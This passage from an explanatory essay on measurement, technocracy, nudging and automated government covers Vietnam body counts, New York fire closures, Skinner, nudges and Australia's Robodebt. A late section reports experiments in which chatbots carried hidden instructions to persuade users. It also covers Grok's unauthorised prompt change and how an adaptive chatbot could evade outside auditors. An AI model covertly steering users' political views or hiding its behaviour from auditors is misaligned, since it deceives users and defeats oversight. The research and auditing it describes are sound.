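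The project with the highest score may be the wrong choice if some projects are measured less accurately than others. Suppose the true value, V, has variance 1 for all projects. One project scores 4 on a poor measure with error variance 3, so its expected value is 4 × 1/4 = 1. Another scores 3 on a better measure with error variance 0.5, so its expected value is 3 × 1/1.5 = 2.

Deliberate gaming adds a third term, G, so M = V + E + G. If every manager inflates the score by exactly 2, and the minister knows it, the harm is small. The minister subtracts 2 from a score of 4 and halves the rest, which gives an expected value of 1. If managers inflate by different amounts that average 2, with the same variance as V and E and independently of both, the minister must take a third of the rest instead of half, and the expected value falls to about 0.67. The minister then knows less about every project,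 including those whose managers did not inflate their scores.

Gaming can also use up effort that would have gone into the work. If a manager spends a week polishing the project's figures instead of working on it, adding 3 to G and taking 1 from V, the score rises by 2 while the project gets worse. In the first model, which includes only ordinary error, a higher score is always evidence of a somewhat better project.

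A small case from the Vietnam War fits this last version. In 1964, American advisers began to judge South Vietnam's coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched each month. The patrols may have reported every search honestly, but according to a South Vietnamese officer cited in Moïse's *The War in Numbers*, they then went where there were the most fishing boats instead of where they were most likely to find the enemy.

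### Body counts

The United States could not measure its progress in Vietnam by the cities it captured. Its commanders hoped to kill or disable communist soldiers faster than the other side could replace them, so the number of enemy dead became one of their most important statistics. The headquarters in Saigon raised the body counts that units reported by 28 percent, and later by 35 percent, to allow for soldiers who died of their wounds or were permanently disabled.

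In Vietnam, an officer who reported few enemy dead risked his career. Norman Schwarzkopf, who later commanded American forces in the Gulf War, recalled telling his superiors after a battle that he didn't know the body count and being told to make one up. *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013) reports that Kinnard overheard a colonel say the Viet Cong were getting harder to find. A general replied that brigade commanders weren't hard to find, implying that the colonel could be replaced.

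Kinnard later sent a 60-item survey to 173 generals who had commanded in Vietnam, according to the Army War College's War Room. He told the Washington Post that 61 per cent considered the body count grossly exaggerated. History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* gives the answer as "often inflated", which is milder. Some of the generals commented harshly, including one who shuddered to think how many American soldiers had died on missions to count bodies.

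Moïse nevertheless thinks that the headquarters probably did not greatly overestimate enemy losses. Many communist soldiers died of disease or under bombing, where nobody could count them, and these deaths roughly balanced the invented ones. Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, also thinks the total was off by no more than 15 or 20 per cent, but because he believes that assessments of artillery and air strikes were fairly careful. Moïse says that troops could seldom inspect the targets.

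Even if the total body count was roughly correct, it was a poor measure because the army also used it to judge individual officers. Askonas points out that field commands usually lasted six or twelve months, which was too short to win a district's trust but long enough to produce a high body count. In Operation Speedy Express, the 9th Division reported 10,899 enemy dead but captured only 748 weapons, about one for every fifteen bodies. One likely explanation is that many of the dead were civilians. Officials who had spent years trying to win over the region's villages were furious, but the army promoted the division's commander, Julian Ewell.

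Headquarters collected over 180 measures, but Askonas argues that nobody could make sense of them without a clearer strategy. He thinks the worst distortions occurred in the field, but Moïse's account of another statistic suggests that headquarters also distorted figures when its own reputation was at stake. In 1967 the official estimate of enemy strength was 297,000, while intelligence analysts had evidence for well over 400,000. The senior commanders feared the press's reaction, so they dropped the militias and political staff from the total, which fell to 235,852.

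On 31 January 1968, as the communists launched the Tet Offensive, the headquarters listed 55,744 North Vietnamese regular troops in the South. By July it accepted that there had been 93,501. The commanders had shaped the earlier number to reassure the public, but it misled the commanders too. Moïse thinks honest figures might have made the offensive less of a surprise.

### New York's fire companies

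The number of fire alarms in New York rose steeply during the 1960s. To control the cost of answering them, Mayor John Lindsay's administration brought in the RAND Corporation, a research organisation best known for its military studies. RAND's analysts needed a measure of how well the city's fire companies protected people. Because it is very hard to tell how many lives and buildings a particular company saves, they relied heavily on response time, which they could measure and predict.

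In 1973, Peter Kolesar and Edward Blum published a square-root law for fire engines. The average distance to the nearest available engine is roughly proportional to the square root of the area per available engine. If a district with sixteen available engines loses one, the average distance grows by about 3 per cent (a factor of √(16/15)), so closing a company looks almost harmless.

The law counts only available engines, so if ten of the sixteen are already out at fires, closing one company leaves five engines instead of six, and the distance grows by nearly 10 per cent. But in *The Fires* (2010), the journalist Joe Flood argues that the models behind the closures assumed that engines were waiting in their firehouses, when in the South Bronx they were often all out at once. He also criticises RAND's conclusion that traffic made little difference to response times.

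From 1972 onwards, the city closed and moved fire companies, including some in poor neighbourhoods with many fires. By Flood's count, seven census tracts in the Bronx lost more than 97 per cent of their buildings to fire and abandonment between 1970 and 1980. Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, in *A Plague on Your Houses* (1998), blame the cuts for much of this destruction. They argue that fires spread through a neighbourhood like a disease, because each burned building drives out tenants and leaves nearby buildings more exposed.

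How much the models were to blame is disputed. Fires were increasing before the first closures, which was why the city wanted help. Landlords were abandoning buildings and some were burning them for the insurance, while banks refused to lend in the area. In 1975 the city nearly went bankrupt and laid off firefighters, and it would have made cuts even without RAND. Comparing districts that lost fire companies with those that kept them doesn't settle the question, because a district with many fires was likely to have more companies to lose.

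Politics also affected which firehouses closed. Flood reports that the department protected companies in neighbourhoods with influential residents and had the analysts rework results it disliked. If so, a better model might have changed little. The budget probably determined roughly how many companies closed, while the models influenced which ones and made the choice look impartial. People in the South Bronx could have told the analysts that the area's fire engines were always out. They had the kind of local knowledge Hayek had in mind, but less power than richer New Yorkers to make anyone use it.

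### Weyl and Alexander on technocracy

In his essay against technocracy, Glen Weyl uses several of Scott's cases to argue more broadly that any formal model leaves things out, and that its designers tend to share a background and so overlook the same things. If the public can judge only the final results, it will discover their mistakes after the damage is done. Weyl therefore wants experts to accept a somewhat less efficient design if outsiders can understand and criticise it.

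The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who wrote the Slate Star Codex review, replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Weyl On Technocracy*. He objects that critics keep returning to Soviet farms, Brasília and the New York planner Robert Moses, which may be famous because they are unusual. Alexander describes other policies in the same hostile language, beginning with compulsory vaccination, which experts imposed despite large protests in nineteenth-century England. He also includes school desegregation, the interstate highways and coronavirus lockdowns.

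Alexander also thinks the word "technocracy" conflates several separate questions, such as whether experts or the public decide, and whether a fixed rule or a person's judgement settles each case. Moses had no formal training in planning, and Brasília's architect never tested his design against an alternative, so neither is evidence against careful experiments. Alexander defends fixed rules as a protection against bias. An admissions officer can reject applicants from a disliked group one at a time without anyone noticing, but everyone can inspect an exam and its marking scheme.

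In *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*, Weyl concedes that he misjudged some of the views he attacked. But he rejects the charge that he used only the usual examples, because he had also criticised recent radio spectrum auctions, whose complicated rules he says rewarded insiders. He also disputes some of the successes Alexander cites. Desegregation depended on decades of activism, and Weyl thinks Taiwan did best against the coronavirus partly because its digital minister, Audrey Tang, had turned away from Silicon Valley's technocratic habits. Weyl designs mechanisms such as auctions for a living and does not object to rules in themselves, provided that their designers justify them in terms other people accept.

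Alexander is right about selection, because a list of only failures or only successes can't show how often expert schemes fail. To find out, somebody would have to take all the large schemes that governments began in some period, including the dull ones, and count how many failed. Weyl is right that some of Alexander's examples are doubtful. Neither point affects the narrower claim that outsiders often know something the designers need.

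Comparing vaccination with farming helps to show where that claim applies. A vaccine works in much the same way in most bodies, so doctors can learn nearly everything important from trials and apply it widely. Farming depends far more on local conditions. Slate Star Codex recounts how colonial experts pressed Tanzanian farmers to plant one crop per field, although the farmers' apparently chaotic mixtures protected the soil and spread the risk of a bad season. Both outcomes are what we would expect from Hayek's distinction between general knowledge and knowledge of time and place.

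Scott's claim that formal plans depend on practical knowledge therefore holds up, most clearly where circumstances vary from place to place. He supports it with the work-to-rule strike, in which employees nearly halt production by doing exactly what the rules require. His account of how officials remake the world to suit their records also holds up, although the foresters were more divided than he suggests. His four conditions are still a plausible warning, but he has not shown that all four are necessary.

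Scott says he is not making a blanket case against planning, but the London Review of Books argues that he implies one by discussing modern agriculture alongside Soviet collectivisation. A blanket case would fail because modern hygiene and public health also rely on general rules, and they have greatly reduced infant deaths.

Even successes like these can reduce human agency. Compulsory vaccination saved lives but took a decision away from parents, and the Vaccination Act of 1898 later let English parents with a conscientious objection opt out.

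## Is shaping people's behaviour another way of taking away their choices?

English parents who opposed compulsory vaccination knew what the government wanted from them and could argue against it. A government can also rearrange people's surroundings so that most of them do what it wants without an order or an argument. The psychologist B. F. Skinner proposed running whole communities this way. Later advocates of "nudging" wanted something much milder, but they shared his view that something is always influencing people's behaviour, so somebody should design that influence well.

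### Operant conditioning

In the 1930s Skinner put hungry rats in a box with a lever. A rat would eventually press the lever by accident, a pellet of food would drop, and the rat would begin to press more often. Skinner called this operant conditioning, because the animal operates on its surroundings and the result changes how likely it is to repeat the action. The pellet is a "reinforcer". If the pellets stop, the rat gradually stops pressing, which Skinner called extinction.

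An experimenter can also build up behaviour that an animal would hardly ever produce by chance. A pigeon might first get grain for turning slightly to the left, then only for a quarter turn, then only for a half, until it turns in full circles. Animals respond very persistently when rewards come only sometimes and unpredictably, as people do at slot machines.

Food reinforces behaviour only if the animal is hungry. The experimenter therefore controls what the animal lacks as well as what it receives.

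### Skinner's programme

Skinner's novel *Walden Two* (1948) describes a rural community of about a thousand people who work roughly four hours a day and earn more credit per hour for unpleasant jobs. Children learn self-control through graded exercises, such as standing hungry in front of a bowl of soup for a few minutes before eating. An unelected board of Planners runs the community. When a visiting philosopher calls this despotism, the founder, Frazier, replies that nobody uses force and everyone does what they want to do. The community has arranged for them to want the right things. Frazier adds that well-meaning people who refuse to control behaviour leave the job to salesmen and demagogues.

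*Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971) makes the same case without the story. Skinner argued that genes and environment determine everything a person does. In his view, people call themselves free when nothing unpleasant is controlling them, so they have learned to resist control by whips and prisons but not by wages or lotteries. He argued that leaving people alone hands control to some other part of their environment. He thought belief in an inner self that chooses freely was preventing people from designing the controls that could end problems such as war and overpopulation.

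The argument uses "control" for two different things: influences with no aim, such as the effect of hot weather on whether people go to the beach, and deliberate planning, in which a planner can adjust the rewards until people comply. Even if every action has a cause, people may find it easier to refuse or reverse an influence when it is one of many uncoordinated ones than when a single board has designed their surroundings.

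### Who directs the conditioners?

The writer C. S. Lewis attacked this kind of programme before Skinner published his. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he argued that humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others, with nature as the instrument. If one generation learned to decide what its descendants would value, those descendants would have less power than their ancestors. Lewis argued that the "Conditioners" who would choose those values could not rely on conscience to guide them, because they would see it as one more thing they could manufacture. They would have only their own impulses, which he attributed to heredity, digestion and chance.

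That last step does not follow, since people can know that their moral feelings have causes and still have them. Lewis's contrast between two kinds of teacher is more useful. He compared the traditional teacher to a grown bird teaching young birds to fly, and the conditioner to a poultry-keeper who raises birds for purposes they know nothing about. Both shape the young, but traditional teachers live by the values they teach, so pupils can hold them to those values.

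Skinner quoted Lewis in 1971 and accepted much of his description. He agreed that some people would shape others, and he was glad to be rid of the inner self that Lewis wanted to save. His protection against abuse was "countercontrol", the influence people have on those who control them, just as a pigeon's behaviour affects what the experimenter does next. He also argued that designers who have to live in the culture they design will suffer from its faults. In the novel, Frazier claims that a despot who made people less happy would lose power to the same degree.

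Many real despots have kept power by making resistance dangerous. Planners who shape what people want from childhood might not need to, because nobody would object. Christianity Today's *Manipulation or Motivation*, a 1972 review of Skinner's book, asked who would design and direct the controlled society. The reviewer noticed that, for Skinner, man is controlled by "an environment largely of his own making". If people make the environment, it matters which people make it and who can stop them. Countercontrol is needed, but Walden Two has no court or electorate that can make the Planners explain themselves.

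The linguist Noam Chomsky (1971) attacked the science in *The Case Against B.F. Skinner*. He argued that Skinner's claims about human behaviour are false if taken literally, and if taken loosely only restate what everybody knows, such as that people are more likely to go to the beach on a warm day. His best example was language. Skinner described knowledge of French as a "repertoire" that a speaker acquires, but people constantly produce sentences they have never heard. To explain why a new English sentence belongs to an English speaker's repertoire and a Chinese one does not, Skinner's followers appealed to "similarity" without defining it. Chomsky thought the explanation required a theory of what goes on inside the speaker, such as a grammar, and Skinner had ruled out such theories in advance.

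Skinner used his own theory to explain his critics' hostility. He argued that science had taken away the credit people used to receive for their achievements, and that animals often become aggressive when a reward stops. This might explain why a critic is angry, but it gives no reason to think the critic is wrong.

Chomsky concluded that Skinner's science was empty enough to suit a libertarian as well as a fascist. He was right that experiments on rats and pigeons do not support a plan for society. But people can control behaviour without a good theory of it, as casinos do, and a programme based on weak science can still harm people who cannot leave.

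### The Senate investigation

Skinner himself named prisons and mental hospitals as places where countercontrol is weak, and American officials were trying out behaviour modification in both. Senator Sam Ervin's Subcommittee on Constitutional Rights investigated. In *Individual Rights and the Federal Role in Behavior Modification*, published in November 1974, its staff found that the federal government was heavily involved in such programmes. According to the study's official abstract, several departments and agencies were funding or approving research without effective review or standards for who could take part. Ervin thought the gravest danger was that the technology gave one person the power to impose values on another, which is close to Lewis's objection.

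In one case the staff described, an institution in Iowa injected inmates with apomorphine, a drug that causes vomiting, for offences such as swearing or failing to get up. In 1973 a federal appeals court ruled that doing this without informed consent was cruel and unusual punishment.

Skinner preferred rewards to punishment, so the Iowa injections are poor evidence against his methods. A federal programme called START, in Springfield, Missouri, was closer to what he favoured. From 1972 the prison service moved inmates it considered troublesome into cells with very few privileges and let them earn privileges back through good behaviour. The inmates had no right to refuse. Like the experimenter with the hungry rat, the staff had to take things away before they could offer them as rewards. The government ended the programme in 1974, after prisoners had gone to court. Countercontrol came from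 judges and elected politicians outside the prison, not from the programme's design.

### The case for nudging

*Nudge* (2008), by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, revived the claim that influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, and customers are more likely to take whatever is there. The manager could arrange the food at random or to maximise profit, but Thaler and Sunstein prefer an arrangement that leaves customers better off by their own standards. They call the way someone presents options "choice architecture". A nudge is any part of it that changes behaviour predictably without forbidding an option or significantly changing people's economic incentives. A reminder to see the dentist is a nudge, but a tax on sugar is not.

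Their best evidence concerns defaults, meaning what happens to people who do nothing. The economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that began to enrol new employees in its pension plan automatically, though anyone could opt out. Participation was 86 per cent, compared with 49 per cent among similar employees who had to sign up. But many of the new members also stayed at the low contribution rate the company had picked, including people who would probably have chosen to save more, which suggests that a default can have a strong effect even when it is badly chosen.

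Nudging differs from Skinner's programme because a person can easily refuse. However, the argument that nudging is unavoidable has a gap similar to the one in Skinner's argument. Some food must come first in a cafeteria, but it does not follow that the government should decide which. Similarly, an employer could require each new employee to tick "yes" or "no" instead of setting a default.

*The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (Dung, 2025) lists the main objections to nudging. Nudges may bypass people's reasoning or lead them to act in ways that do not reflect what they really want. A government may also use nudges to impose its own values, possibly in ways that neither individuals nor voters can see. Some critics add that nudging draws attention away from the deeper causes of a problem. For instance, a government may remind people to save without examining why their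 wages leave them so little to put aside.

The charge of manipulation is weaker if nudges still work on people who know about them. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, reports research in which telling people about a nudge did not change its effect. The effect depended on whether they already wanted the option the nudge favoured. This suggests many nudges help people do what they intended rather than trick them.

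The objection about accountability applies even when nobody is tricked. A passenger who loses a seat on an overbooked flight knows it and wants to complain, but someone who stays in a poor pension fund because it was the default may never realise that anybody made a decision. Thaler and Sunstein reply that officials should use only nudges they would be willing to defend in public. This is a sensible rule, but it doesn't require officials to actually defend their nudges. Voters can hold officials to it only if the government publishes what it is doing and some outside body checks.

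### How strong are nudges?

In a 2022 meta-analysis, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 results from 212 publications on nudges. They found that nudges moved behaviour by an average of 0.43 standard deviations (*d* = 0.43). That would be a substantial effect, equivalent to raising IQ by about six and a half points.

But researchers are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect than one that finds nothing, so averaging published results usually overstates the effect. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data with a method that averages over several models of this bias, and the estimated effect fell to 0.04. Using only the most precise result from each study, they got 0.11.

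The title of their paper is stronger than its results. In the main analysis, the data were about equally likely whether or not there was an average effect. In the analysis of the most precise results, the data were about three times as likely if there was one. Maier and colleagues also found that the effects of nudges varied widely, so some may work even if the average is close to zero. Providing information seemed to have no effect, but changing the structure of a choice, which includes setting defaults, had an estimated effect of 0.12 to 0.23, with a lot of uncertainty.

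Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that the near-zero average depends on assuming that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. If that curve is centred near zero, almost as many nudges backfire as succeed, yet 91 per cent of the published estimates are positive. The model can be right only if researchers left many backfiring nudges unpublished. The data would also fit a world in which most nudges do very little, a few do a great deal and hardly any backfire.

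It may not make sense to average these studies at all. In *Meaningless Means #1* (2022), Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn examined some of the most extreme results. The largest, *d* = 3.08, came from a cafeteria that sometimes served pasta portions 50% larger than usual, and people ate more when they were served more. The scientist who ran that study told them it had not involved a nudge. A civil servant planning a reminder letter learns nothing about its likely effect from an average that includes this result.

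Evidence from governments avoids some of these problems. *RCTs to scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) uses the complete records of two large American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for public agencies. Across 126 randomised trials with 23 million people, nudges increased the share who did what the agency wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points. The average in trials published in academic journals was 8.7 points. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 per cent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges themselves.

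Neither number is exact. In another post on their blog, Data Colada, Simmons and his co-authors show that the academic average drops from 8.7 to 6.4 without one paper, in which telling shoppers that organic and ordinary bananas cost the same supposedly tripled the organic share. The government figure may be a little high too, because Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, found suggestive signs of selective reporting in the nudge units' trials. They compared 32 of one unit's plans with its final reports and found that 28 of the plans did not specify a sample size.

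DellaVigna and Linos also left changes of default, the most powerful kind of nudge, out of their sample, so the 1.4 points do not include their effect. The pension study suggests that whoever sets a default may steer most of the people it covers, whereas governments that send better-worded letters are not steering whole populations.

Dung argues that weak nudges, which might seem to threaten human agency less, are harder to justify than strong ones, because as a nudge gets weaker, its benefits shrink faster than some of its harms. Suppose a ministry secretly uses a psychological technique in letters to a million people, and 14,000 more of them pay a bill on time. The ministry has hidden its method from all one million, including the 986,000 whose behaviour did not change. This argument does not apply to a plain reminder, which hides nothing.

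### Hypernudges

A default option or the layout of a cafeteria shelf is the same for everybody until someone changes it. The legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the term "hypernudge" in 2017 for choice settings that software personalises and continuously updates. Her examples include satellite navigation, which suggests a new route when a driver ignores the old one, and Facebook's news feed.

Suppose a bank uses an app to sell loans. The app shows a customer an offer on Monday morning, and she ignores it. When it repeats the offer just after a warning about her overdraft, she opens it, so the app starts timing its offers that way. It also compares her with a million other customers to find which wording works on people like her. The bank can keep all this information and use it later to sell her insurance.

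The app is closer to Skinner's laboratory than a cafeteria is, because it observes each response and adjusts what comes next. The customer can still decline every offer, but the app keeps changing its offers to find one she will accept. She also cannot compare notes with other customers, because they see different offers. A newspaper can criticise a bad pension default because it is the same for everyone. Yeung also doubted that consent solves the problem, since hardly anyone can keep track of what happens to their data after they agree to a company's terms.

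She shows that hypernudges are harder to contest than ordinary nudges, but we need evidence to know whether they are also more powerful. Experiments with conversational AI have tested two features of hypernudges, personalisation and concealment, though in political persuasion rather than sales.

### Experiments with persuasive chatbots

Personalisation increased chatbots' persuasiveness less than many people feared. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, analysed about 91,000 conversations in which chatbots tried to change people's political views. They gave some models a participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on details such as age and party. This made the chatbots slightly more persuasive, but using a larger model or training it to persuade had a much greater effect. The most persuasive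 chatbots tended to make the most checkable factual claims in a conversation. The methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

Other experiments compare chatbots with people. Chen, Kalla and Le's *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that began in August 2025. Some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video of a person arguing for immigration, while others discussed the subject with a chatbot. The chatbots changed more minds. But the chatbot wrote a median of 614 words and could answer objections, so this comparison partly measures the advantage of a conversation over a short video. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has both sides communicate by text, and the AI is still more persuasive.

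A participant who knows that a chatbot is arguing a case can argue back, so these studies are mostly about persuasion rather than behavioural engineering. People exercise agency when they change their minds after hearing good reasons, but this can be hard to tell apart from being misled. *DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes using deliberative polls, in which ordinary citizens study an issue and discuss it together, as a standard. It compares how opinions shifted in these polls with how they shift after a conversation with one of six models on the same topics. A match would be reassuring, though a chatbot could in principle produce the same shift by making things up.

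Lewis feared influence that people do not notice, and a recent field experiment tested something like it. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Everyone spent four weeks getting used to the service. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everybody, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

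Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In an imaginary vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden method would shift the result by about 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero in this sample, and the open conversation would shift it by about 21.

The hidden chatbot had few chances to persuade. It raised basic income in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, although the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings, and 40 per cent of its users never encountered the subject. But this does not fully explain the result, because the third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, and their opinions moved no further. A passing remark is probably just a weak argument.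 The chatbot's users were also slightly more likely than others to call it biased, and were less willing to keep using it.

The tenfold difference somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately but that of the hidden remarks sometimes weeks later. Among users who had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the hidden method moved opinion by about 0.1, though Velez and colleagues caution against reading this comparison as causal. Fading also does not fully explain the difference. In a separate test, the chatbot praised social media to people the researchers had paid to discuss it, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later.

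These experiments make one part of the older fear more plausible. Skinner lacked a technology that could reliably change adults' opinions, and a company that runs a chatbot now has one, provided that people will discuss the subject with it. The experiments do not support the idea of a population steered without its knowledge, though that could change if more people ask chatbots for political advice. In late September 2026, about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting, and only about 0.01 per cent asked whom or what to vote for. A company could also train a model to be subtler than the one in these experiments, which only had written instructions, and a shift of one point would be enough to decide a close election.

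Those instructions are easy to change. In May 2025 Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about baseball. His company, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed at once because it was so crude. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could catch subtler attempts by regularly sending a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers become more political. But if the chatbot adapts to each user, as Yeung's hypernudges do, auditors who use test accounts may never see what it tells anyone else.

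## What happened when governments automated decisions about individuals?

A welfare office that wrongly decides someone owes it money can take the money, whereas a chatbot can only try to persuade people. Governments began automating such decisions long before chatbots existed. Some of the results were disastrous, and critics of AI in government now cite these failures as often as they cite Weber.

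### From the street to the system

In the early 1960s, Dutch officials decided who received a student grant and how large it was, largely as they saw fit. They knew many of the students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were getting on. They also gave women smaller grants because women could supposedly sew their own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car might conclude the student needed no help. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) uses the officials' workplace to show how computers changed large agencies that make thousands of routine decisions.

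The political scientist Michael Lipsky called officials like these "street-level bureaucrats", because they deal directly with the public and have real discretion. When the grants office bought computers in the mid-1960s, it used them to store records and print letters. But a computer could print standard decisions only if officials sorted cases into standard categories, which required them to collect standard information. Automating each step therefore pushed the office to standardise the step before it. By the early 1980s, officials mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's proposed decision. Bovens and Zouridis call this a "screen-level bureaucracy".

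In a system-level bureaucracy, software handles routine cases, and a person looks at one only if somebody objects. The Netherlands was moving towards this system for speeding fines by the 1990s. A police officer who stopped a driver could once let them off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. After 1990, cameras and computers imposed a fixed fine whatever the circumstances. At first, the agency that collected the fines did not print its telephone number on the notice.

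In such an agency, discretion moves to the people who design the system, who have to turn vague words in a law into exact instructions. In the student finance system, for instance, designers had to decide how software would apply the rules on travel expenses, and a court later rejected their interpretation. A designer's misreading affects everyone the rule covers, rather than the people on one caseworker's caseload, and the designer never meets those affected. Bovens and Zouridis see this as mainly a question of political control and accountability rather than of legality, because designers are in effect writing rules, and it is unclear who they answer to.

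*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that by 2014 a computer decided 77 per cent of Dutch child benefit cases. Agencies have also linked their systems, so the tax office's figure for a person's income goes into a national database that other agencies use to set benefits. One wrong figure can therefore affect several payments, and each agency can truthfully say it only used the number it received. But the paper also cites studies in which front-line staff kept some discretion, partly by choosing how to enter a case into the system.

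### How Robodebt created false debts

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. The law based a person's benefit on what they earned in each fortnight, but the tax office had only the total an employer had paid over a longer period, often the whole year. The software divided this total evenly between the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

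Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. The tax office has a yearly total of A$26,000, which the software spreads evenly across the year as A$1,000 a fortnight. For simplicity, suppose the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

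| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income the software assumes | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | none claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on the assumed income | none claimed | A$50 |
| Apparent overpayment | none | A$450 |

Over thirteen fortnights this comes to A$5,850. Robodebt added a 10 per cent penalty, so the person owes A$6,435 despite having reported everything correctly.

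The software also underestimated this person's income in the first half of the year, but that error could not reduce the debt because they claimed nothing then. People tend to claim benefits when they are earning less than usual, which is when a yearly average overstates their income. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed the scheme's data for the official inquiry, had warned about averaging in 2017. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he recalls thinking at the time that "they can't possibly have done that".

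For years before Robodebt, the department had compared its records with the tax office's, but it used a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Officers investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacting the person and, if necessary, the employer. The inquiry's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains that under Robodebt the mismatch could itself establish the debt unless the person disproved it. Disproving it could mean finding payslips from five years earlier, although the department's own website had told people to keep them for six months.

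Many people never saw the letter, because the department sent it to an old address or to an online account they no longer checked. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people contacted the department. If someone did not reply, the software averaged their income and raised a debt. By late January 2017, it had done this to 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those it had processed under the online version of the scheme.

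Officials had also taken advice on "behavioural insights", the research behind nudging. They left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. They could hardly have defended this in public, which is the test Thaler and Sunstein set for nudges.

### Five years of warnings

The government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt itself. Officials knew of the legal problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A memo to ministers in February 2015 mentioned that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next month did not mention averaging and falsely stated that officials would calculate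 payments the same way as before.

In September 2016 the department expanded the scheme from a trial with about 1,000 people to 20,000 letters a week. Newspapers soon reported many obviously false debts, and the main association of welfare charities wrote to the minister to explain the effects of averaging. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, opened an inquiry. Social Services gave him new legal advice that supported averaging without citing any law. When he pressed for the earlier advice, senior officials gave it to him but falsely said that the scheme had since changed. He reported in April 2017 that the system complied with the law, and ministers used his report to dismiss critics for years. Weber had worried that an outsider who checks officials must rely on what they choose to reveal.

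People could appeal to a tribunal, and some of its members ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. The department corrected those debts but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish its decisions at this level, which made them easier to ignore. The appeals worked for the people who brought them, but the system was still an accountability sink because the tribunal's findings never changed the rule.

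In August 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that averaging was not permissible, and officials left it as a draft. When a woman named Masterton took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. In September the Solicitor-General advised that an average alone could not establish a debt. In November the government stopped relying on averages alone, and in a second case, brought by a woman named Amato, the court declared her debt invalid.

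### Who paid and who answered

The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people, and the debts it cancelled totalled A$1.751 billion. In 2020 it settled a class action on terms that included A$112 million in compensation. Lawyers reopened that settlement after the official inquiry uncovered new evidence, and in June 2026 a Federal Court judge approved another A$548.5 million, including A$475 million for about 125,000 people. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The cancelled debts and two settlements add up to about that much, so most of the cost seems to be money that the government had no right to. According to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, claimants should receive their money before the end of 2026.

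Money does not repair all of the damage. SBS News reports that some people went without food and that others died by suicide because of the scheme.

A newly elected government set up a Royal Commission in 2022, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes. It had the powers that Weber wanted parliamentary committees to have, and it used them to obtain more than 958,000 documents and question 115 witnesses. Holmes concluded in 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She also found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

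She referred six people to Australia's anti-corruption body. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them, Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had misled officials preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Wilson had misled the Ombudsman. Neither will be prosecuted, because their key admissions are inadmissible in a criminal court. The investigators cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who approved the scheme's development as a minister and later became prime minister, and Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department that ran it.

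The findings support Dennis Thompson's view that an inquiry can identify individual responsibility even when many officials contribute to a decision. But it took eleven years to establish what Withnell did in 2015, and the consequence for him was a published finding.

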